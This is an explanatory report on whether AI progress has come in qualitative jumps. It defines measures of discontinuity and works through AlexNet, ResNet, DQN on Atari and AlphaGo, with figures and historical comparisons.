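# Qualitative transitions in AI capability, from AlexNet to autonomous agents

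## What a qualitative change in capability could mean

A qualitative transition in AI capability is a change after which AI systems can do a kind of thing they could not usefully do before. In 2012 the best-known neural networks labeled photographs. In the years that followed, AI systems beat champions at Go, and language models began to write essays and computer code. By late 2026 AI agents were finishing software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. Researchers disagree about how many of these steps were changes in kind. Some look like steady trends that reached a useful level, and some may seem sudden because of how people scored the tests. Researchers also disagree partly because they use "jump", "emergence" and "discontinuity" to mean different things.

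### Networks, scores and agents

A neural network is a program built from many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. In an image network, the early layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

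Training sets the parameters automatically. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A language model usually predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. This stage, pretraining, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, either on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and receives a reward or a penalty. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes, though the word can also mean the hardware.

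Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −ln p, and the reported figure is the average over a long text. The loss is 0.69 for a word the model gave an even chance and 4.6 for a word it gave one chance in a hundred. Developers cannot tell from the average which tasks the model will be able to do, so they use benchmarks to find out.

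A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two strong models from 2024 and 2025 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easier test, so their scores would not reflect the difference in capability either.

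A capabilities index is meant to get around this by estimating a single score from many benchmarks, using models tested on several of them to link the scales. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores about 137 on it, and o3, from April 2025, scores about 147. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own variant (AECI) with many internal benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI* the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A single score also hides differences in performance across tasks. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

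The word "agent" is harder to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says the term has no widely accepted definition and adopts five components from earlier work: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goals and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as a system that plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. For most purposes, it is enough to say that an agent chooses actions, observes their results and continues until a task is done or abandoned. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model can be one if it runs in a loop with a web browser and a folder of files.

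### Four things people mean

A break in trend occurs when progress on a measure arrives well ahead of what its history predicted. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) surveys nearly forty technological trends and identifies ten events, including this one, that each brought more than a century of progress at once.

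Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of schedule if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But Grace estimates that it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has units that stay the same size, as degrees Celsius do, so the claim that a model was "a big leap" has no firm basis.

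A qualitative change can also be a change of mechanism, in which a network starts solving a task by a different internal method, whether or not its score changes. Boiling is a physical analogy. The water stays at 100 °C while it turns to steam, and its molecules remain the same, but their arrangement changes and engineers need different equations to describe it. Similarly, one network may add two numbers by recalling sums from its training and another by carrying digits, yet both could get the same score on a short test. Telling the methods apart requires examining the networks' internals or using questions on which the two methods give different answers.

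One kind of qualitative change is a new range of tasks, meaning that AI systems now regularly succeed at a class of tasks at which they had almost always failed. Similarly, a child who learns to read becomes able to read road signs, recipes and letters from relatives at about the same time. A single impressive demonstration may come long before regular success. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, carried messages for about a month before it failed, and eight years passed before a second one worked.

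Finally, a system can pass a practical threshold, which happens when people begin to rely on it, even if the underlying progress was steady. Similarly, builders may extend a bridge by the same length every week, but nobody can use it until it reaches the far bank. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) uses a similar example of boats that improve gradually until they can reach the next island.

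AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, doubts that thresholds of this kind often cause a large jump in value. If a gun that fired at just over 500 metres per second were worth a hundred times more than one that fired at just under, manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to make it. Buyers would pay accordingly, so value for money would barely change even if muzzle speed rose sharply. The group says this argument is theoretical and has little evidence behind it. The argument also applies only where people know the threshold exists and can pay to reach it early. That is less obviously true of a general-purpose technology whose makers keep discovering new uses for it.

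### How they come apart

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a qualitative change by some criteria but not others. It took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner, and was one of the largest breaks in Grace's collection when measured by speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have flown the whole distance, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until their range reached 1,600 miles, when years of gains in speed showed up in the record at once. The flight therefore brought a new range of tasks and a break in one trend, but no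 new principle of flight and no comparable break in the speed of aircraft.

Other cases show some of these changes without the others. The *Great Eastern* broke the trend in ship size but ran at a loss for years because nobody needed a ship that big, though it later laid the second Atlantic cable. Doctors came to depend on penicillin, yet Grace found no break in the trend for American syphilis cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug was in wide use. Penicillin seems to have been little more effective than the previous treatment, but far less unpleasant. Nuclear weapons used a new physical mechanism and brought an enormous break in the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction.

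A steady trend can also change the methods of a whole field. Jacob Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) gives the example of machine translation. Warren Weaver proposed in 1949 that computers could translate by statistics, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The method needed millions of sentences, which would have been difficult to use before the price of storage gradually fell. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990.

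"Was it a real jump?" therefore has no answer until somebody says which of the four they mean, and on which measure.

### Anderson's essay

Writers on AI usually trace the idea that more of the same can become something different to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson argued against colleagues who held that only the search for elementary laws counted as fundamental science. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a small set of known laws, but denied that this implies the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who has the laws could work out the rest of the world from them. Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would predict by extrapolating from a few, and finding the rules for those properties takes as much invention as finding the elementary laws did. For this reason, Anderson did not consider chemistry to be applied physics,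 although it obeys the laws of physics.

The argument's examples are molecules of increasing weight. Ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of hydrogens. The laws of motion are the same for a pyramid pointing up and one pointing down. Ammonia flips between the two about 30 billion times a second, so on average it has the same symmetry and points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is much heavier still. In theory it must flip eventually, but nobody had seen it do so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is either left-handed or right-handed and stays that way. Chemists have to treat its handedness as fixed, even though the underlying laws (at the precision that matters here) are the same for left and right.

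Physicists call this broken symmetry. No new law came in at any point along the series. The rate of flipping fell until it no longer made sense to think about flipping at all. Anderson then discusses crystals and superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before anyone did. In the theory, transitions are strictly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. An atomic nucleus has too few particles to do more than approach a definite shape. The essay ends with a joke in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different and Hemingway agrees that they have more money.

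Of the four senses above, Anderson's claim is closest to a change of mechanism. It concerns which description of a system works at which size, and implies nothing about whether a test score will jump. In AI, the meaning of "emergence" shifted. Steinhardt used it broadly, for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Later in 2022, according to the review *Emergence* (2025), Jason Wei and colleagues took a general definition from Anderson's essay and narrowed it for language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that a trend fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their account combines a new range of tasks with a failed forecast and does not cover what happens inside the network.

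Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that Anderson's point has been lost. On their account, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description now predicts it, as the equations of fluid flow predict water without tracking individual molecules. The change need not be abrupt. They are also cautious about the analogy itself, because a crystal's order arises among atoms that nobody adjusted, while training tunes every parameter of a network towards a target. "Trained" or "learned" may therefore already say everything that "emergent" was meant to say. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues instead that Anderson's definition fits ever larger models well enough. Krakauer and colleagues seem right about the word, but a model that used to fail at three-digit addition and now passes has still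 changed what its users can do with it, whatever the change is called.

### Why it matters to a forecaster

Most forecasts of AI extrapolate past trends. Steinhardt thinks this approach undermines itself, because one of those trends is that trends are breaking more often. The evidence is four shifts, dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Steinhardt concedes that selection and the vividness of recent events probably bias the list, and four shifts are weak evidence of an acceleration. Grace's survey found that large, clear breaks were rare, making up about 1.4% of new data points but around 14% of all progress. Even that rate is likely too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed prone to sudden jumps.

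When a trend breaks, the forecaster gets the date wrong, and often the later growth rate too. Fifteen of the trends in the survey had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a break. A forecaster who adjusts for the jump but keeps the old growth rate will probably underestimate progress again.

A forecast of a system's benchmark score can be exactly right even when the system reaches that score by a new mechanism. Predictions about its performance on other problems can still be wrong, because it may handle problems unlike those on the benchmark better or worse than earlier systems with the same score did.

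For a new range of tasks, there may be no past trend to extrapolate. A model that repeatedly scores zero on a hard benchmark could be one step from success or ten. AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, because its method would count the first scooter ever made as infinitely many years of progress.

Practical thresholds are easier to forecast, since the trend line can be correct and the forecaster only needs to know where the threshold is. Rockets before 1957 are an example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace thinks someone who had plotted rocket speeds and noticed how quickly they were gaining on aircraft could have predicted the first intercontinental missile's effect on the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York, which fell from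 about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

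## 2012 to 2015: AlexNet and image recognition

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. First, a procedure written by researchers turned each image into features, numbers describing things like the direction of the edges in each small patch. Then a standard statistical method learned from labelled examples which features indicated a cat and which indicated a bus. Only the second stage learned from data, so much of the progress came from people designing better features. A minority of researchers thought a neural network could learn the features too, starting from the raw pixels.

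Researchers could compare the two approaches on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. From 2010, a yearly contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program made five guesses for every test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Blind guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The winning errors were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Both winners relied on hand-designed features.

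### How AlexNet worked

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network behind the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky, then a graduate student at the University of Toronto. The network has 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons in eight layers, the first five of which are convolutional.

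A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every pixel value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right gives a large sum at a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The sums from all positions form a map of where that pattern occurs. Because the weights stay the same as the filter moves, a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

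This also greatly reduces the number of parameters. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. Giving every neuron in that layer its own weight for every input value would take about 38 billion. The second layer detects patterns in the maps from the first, the third detects patterns in the maps from the second, and so on through the fifth. After three of these five layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes an object's exact position matter less. The network's last three layers connect every neuron to every neuron in the layer before, and the final one gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Training set the filters along with all the other weights, so no one chose them by hand.

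Each neuron also passes its sum through a simple function. Many earlier networks used an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. Training uses the function's slope to calculate how to change each weight, and the slope of tanh is only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so learning is slow. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive input. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the same training error six times faster with ReLU than with tanh.

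With 60 million parameters, the network could also have memorised its training images instead of learning anything general. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, too few to determine 60 million parameters. One remedy was to vary the images. During training, the program cut a random 224-by-224-pixel square out of each 256-by-256 photograph and sometimes mirrored it, which gave 2,048 versions of every image, although they were very similar.

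Another remedy was dropout. Each time the network processed a training image, the program gave each neuron in two of the last three layers a 50% chance of being switched off. No neuron could then depend on particular others, so each had to compute something useful alongside many different combinations of neurons. For testing, the program switched all the neurons back on and halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but the network overfitted badly without it.

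Training on ordinary processors would have taken far too long. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, can do thousands of simple multiplications at once, and convolution consists mostly of those. Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which had cost about $500 each when they came out. One card did not have enough memory for the whole network, so each held half of the filters, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and covered the 1.2 million images about 90 times. The paper's introduction ends with a forecast that the results would improve with faster GPUs and bigger datasets, even if nobody changed the method.

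### The result and its precursors

The entry won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, five of which had the design described above. The other two had an additional convolutional layer, and the team had first trained them on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images, and then on the contest's subset. The team's best entry without the extra images had an error of 16.4%. On the test photographs from the 2010 contest, a single network had an error of 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner. Averaging and extra data therefore explain only a small part of the lead.

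Chance does not explain the result either. The test set had 100,000 photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval for the entry's 16.4% error rate at 16.0 to 16.8%.

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories built a series of convolutional networks, called LeNet, between 1988 and 1998, and cash machines used them to read cheques. AlexNet has essentially the same design and training algorithm, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data.

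Researchers had also trained large convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported results in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* from networks of six to ten layers that learned from raw pixels. The group's networks won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Their error rate on a set of German traffic signs was 0.54%, about half the human rate and a third of the next-best program's. They lowered the best error rate from 10.0% to 6.5% on handwritten Chinese, with 3,755 different characters, and from 18.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Cireşan and colleagues thought hardware was the main reason such networks had become practical. They estimated that computers were over 60,000 times faster than in the early 1990s, and that graphics cards added another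 factor of 50 to 100.

AlexNet mostly added size and variety. Its input images had over 20 times as many pixels as the traffic signs, and it had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object in ordinary photographs. ReLU and dropout helped make a network of that size trainable. AlexNet therefore used the same basic mechanism as LeNet, but it replaced the method that had been winning the ImageNet contest. Earlier ImageNet scores showed no sign of this change, though someone who had followed the smaller contests might have guessed that learned features would soon win at ImageNet too.

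### The size of the break

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a break in trend by dividing the progress since the last data point by the earlier rate of progress per year, then subtracting the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls one "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

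The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4% entry is the fairest one to compare, since it used no extra training images. Its error rate was 9.4 points below the 2011 winner's, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves a surplus of 2.9 years.

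A linear scale is probably the wrong one, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage cuts count as equal progress. The 2011 winner made 8.5% fewer errors than the 2010 winner, and AlexNet made 36% fewer than the 2011 winner. At the 2010 to 2011 rate, AlexNet's improvement would have taken ln(25.8/16.4) ÷ ln(28.2/25.8) = 0.453 ÷ 0.089 = 5.1 years, which is 4.1 years more than the one year it took.

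AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same results, rounded to three and four years. It adds a third scale, the reciprocal of the error rate, on which the surplus is about six years. All three figures are below ten years, so AI Impacts does not count AlexNet as a substantial discontinuity. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates 10 to 25 years for Eli Whitney's cotton gin and about 7,000 years for nuclear weapons.

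| Scale | Surplus at 16.4% error | Surplus at 15.3% error | Error needed in 2012 for a ten-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | below zero |
| Logarithmic | 4.1 years | 4.9 years | 9.7% |
| Reciprocal | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 13.3% |

On the linear scale, even a perfect program would have fallen short of the ten-year standard in 2012, as the last column shows. At 2.4 points a year, eleven years of progress is 26.4 points, which is more than the entire 2011 error. The finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity is therefore informative only on the other two scales.

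The estimates are also fragile because they rely on a rate calculated from only two results. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the linear surplus would have been 7.8 years. At 24.6%, it would have been 1.3. The organisers also changed the test, replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapping another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the size of the task stayed the same, but the breeds may have made the 2012 test harder. The best program with hand-designed features did slightly worse that year than the 2011 winner had. AlexNet was therefore well ahead of every rival and roughly three to six years ahead of the short trend before it, but that trend was not yet established.

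### From AlexNet to ResNet

The change was clearer in the pace of progress than in any single year's result. Most teams in the ImageNet contest switched to convolutional networks in 2013, and nearly all had by 2014. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
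| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (contest data only) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 47% |

From 2012 to 2015 the winning error fell by about 40% a year. AlexNet's proportional improvement was smaller than either of the last two in the table. If errors had kept falling by 8.5% a year from 2011, the winner would not have reached 3.57% until about 2033. A linear extrapolation gives about 2020. The faster decline fits Grace's finding that sharp changes in growth rate usually coincide with a break.

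The later gains also needed new ideas. AlexNet had eight layers and the best networks of 2014 had about 20, but just adding more layers stopped helping. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two plain networks that differed only in depth. The 34-layer network's first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, against 27.9% for the 18-layer network. The deeper network also made more errors on its own training images, so memorisation was not the cause. It could have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input along unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

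Kaiming He and colleagues made it easy for layers to learn to pass their input along unchanged. In a residual network, or ResNet, a shortcut carries the input x of each small group of layers around the group and adds it to what the layers compute, F(x), so the group produces F(x) + x. To pass x along unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. With shortcuts, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%. The researchers went on to build a 152-layer network and won the 2015 contest by averaging the outputs of several networks.

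Greater accuracy did not always require more computation. The 34-layer ResNet needs 3.6 billion operations to process an image, compared with 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading design from 2014. SqueezeNet, which researchers at DeepScale, Berkeley and Stanford released in 2016, matched AlexNet's accuracy with a file 510 times smaller.

The contest soon left little room for improvement. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error was 2.25% in 2017 and that the organisers then retired the classification task.

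### Comparison with people

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% and called it the first published result to beat people on this test. Russakovsky and colleagues based the human figure of 5.1% on one volunteer, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about a minute each. The volunteer used a web page that listed all the categories with 13 sample pictures for each. A second volunteer, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, and about half of those errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

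A sample of 1,500 has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points means very little. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% beat that one person more clearly. Two people together might still have beaten ResNet, since at least one of the two volunteers was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs they both labeled.

The choice of categories also affected the comparison. The first volunteer's most common mistake was confusing similar animals, which accounted for 37% of the volunteer's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Without those mistakes, the volunteer's error rate would fall from 5.1% to about 3.2%, and GoogLeNet's from 6.8% to about 6.3%. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the volunteer with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with colour-filtered photographs. It also struggled with drawings, statues and soft toys, none of which caused the volunteer any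 errors. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

Networks passed quickly through the range between a beginner and a trained person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that computers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to reach that of a trained one. The method did not change at either point. The practical consequences depended on the job, since an error rate of 5% may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but not for steering a car.

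### Other tasks, and the limits

The stronger reason to call this a qualitative change is that the learned features were useful for other tasks. Researchers could take a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and continue training it on a different task. Filters for edges, textures and simple shapes are useful for most photographs, so the network did not have to learn them again.

There was some evidence of this in 2012. AlexNet's makers also won the contest's localisation task, in which a program must draw a box around the object it names. Their error rate was 34.2%, against 50.0% for the runner-up, although Russakovsky and colleagues considered the winners' method of placing the boxes weaker than the runner-up's.

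Object detection is harder than classification because the program must find every object from a list of 200 kinds. The best score nearly doubled in a year, from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014. It is unclear how much of that gain came from reusing ImageNet. Most of the leading teams in 2014 added the classification photographs to their training data, but in the two cases that Russakovsky and colleagues could check, this added only 1.3 and 3.4 points. One team gained nearly six points from better methods alone. Kaiming He and colleagues offered better evidence in 2015 that such reuse helped. Their deeper features improved detection by 28% in relative terms on COCO, a separate collection of photographs. Their ResNets also won the 2015 COCO contests in detection and in segmentation, which means marking the exact outline of each object. A design developed for classifying photographs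 was now the best starting point for several other tasks.

Each of those tasks still needed its own training and its own labels. People had to draw boxes around hundreds of thousands of objects before a network could learn to do the same, and that network still could not outline a shape or answer a question about the scene. AlexNet could only choose from a list of 1,000 names, and it spread its probabilities over those names even when the object in the image was not on the list. It could label a photograph of a restaurant, but it could not answer a question about whether the tables were free. Models that take on new tasks without separate training came several years later, from work on language.

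## 2013 to 2019: systems that learned to play games

An image classifier such as AlexNet gives one answer and stops. In a game, every move changes the position the player faces next, and it may take hundreds of moves to find out whether an early one was good. Programs that learned to act over such long sequences existed before AlexNet. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came to play at least as well as the best humans. The same method did worse in chess, Go and checkers. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that this led to a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice pushed the program into a wide range of positions.

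### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, an agent observes a state s (in a video game, the recent screens), chooses an action a (a joystick movement) and receives a reward r (the change in the score). Nobody tells it which action was right. It has to learn to act so that it collects as much reward as possible over the whole game, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a point 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

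One approach, Q-learning, estimates a number Q*(s, a) for every action in every state. This is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and E is the average over random outcomes. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

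The agent can also use the equation to learn. Suppose it currently values a move at 5. It makes the move, gets a reward of 1, and values the best action on the next screen at 6. With γ at 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training shifts the estimate from 5 towards 6.4. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the moments that score points to the moves that led to them.

### Atari

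A game has far too many possible screens for a table of values, so Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind used a convolutional network to estimate the values. Their deep Q-network (DQN) took in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output a value for each joystick action. During training it usually took the action with the highest value, but sometimes acted at random in case another action worked better. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

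Consecutive screens are nearly identical, which makes them poor training data. If the network currently tends to move left, its training data will also come mostly from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore stored its last million steps and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without it.

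The 2013 version of DQN played seven Atari games with the same design and settings for each. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. A 2015 version played 49 games, beating earlier methods on 43 and reaching at least 75% of the human level on 29, according to *Nature DQN*. On this scale, random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, so a program's score is 100 × (program − random) ÷ (human − random).

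Deep learning may not deserve all the credit for DQN's Atari scores. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built some of the assumptions in DQN's design into a simple linear method, which scored competitively with DQN. Scores also kept rising quickly. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that by March 2016 the best programs had a median score well above 100% of the human level and a mean of around 600%. Atari programs were near the human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015.

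DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and get past a rolling skull to reach a key, and scores nothing until then. Q-learning has no value to spread backwards until the agent has found a reward, and DQN could find one only by chance. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices in a row, each with a one in four chance of being right, random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

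In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got around this by starting the program from points that human players had already reached, and the program's results improved substantially. People don't need this help because they already know that keys open doors and skulls signal danger. Researchers did not report success across a set of 57 Atari games until 2020, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts.

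### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games are longer. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula based largely on which pieces are left, but nobody managed to write a good formula for Go.

From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many games to the end with random moves for both sides and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives an example in which move A wins 73% of its random games and move B wins 54%, so A looks better. The program then spends more time on promising moves and looks further ahead from them. By 2014, such programs played like very strong amateurs.

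DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The team first trained it to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team then trained a copy of the network by having it play against older versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

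A value network estimates who will win from a given position. The first version was trained on complete human games and mostly memorised their results, because positions from the same game are very similar and share one outcome. Its error was 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained the network on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the error was nearly the same on training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

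During the search, AlphaGo repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result so far of trying that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P ÷ (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits. This ratio is 0.04 for a move with a probability of 0.4 and nine visits, and 0.1 for a move with a probability of 0.1 and no visits. The search therefore starts with moves a strong player would consider but soon tries the others. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout to the end of the game. When the search ends, it plays the move it visited most.

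AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, and won 4–1.

### Was 2016 a break in trend?

Many people thought computers were years away from beating top Go players. In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer victory at Go might be a hundred or more years away, in a passage Wei quotes in *Notch one more for computers*. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed another ten years, though he disliked making predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had slowed and expected programs to match the top professionals "eventually". Silver and colleagues wrote that people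 had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously and that the pessimists were easy to cherry-pick. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in 2015. His forecast was one year early if the milestone is Lee's defeat, and two years early if it is AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, the milestone used in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

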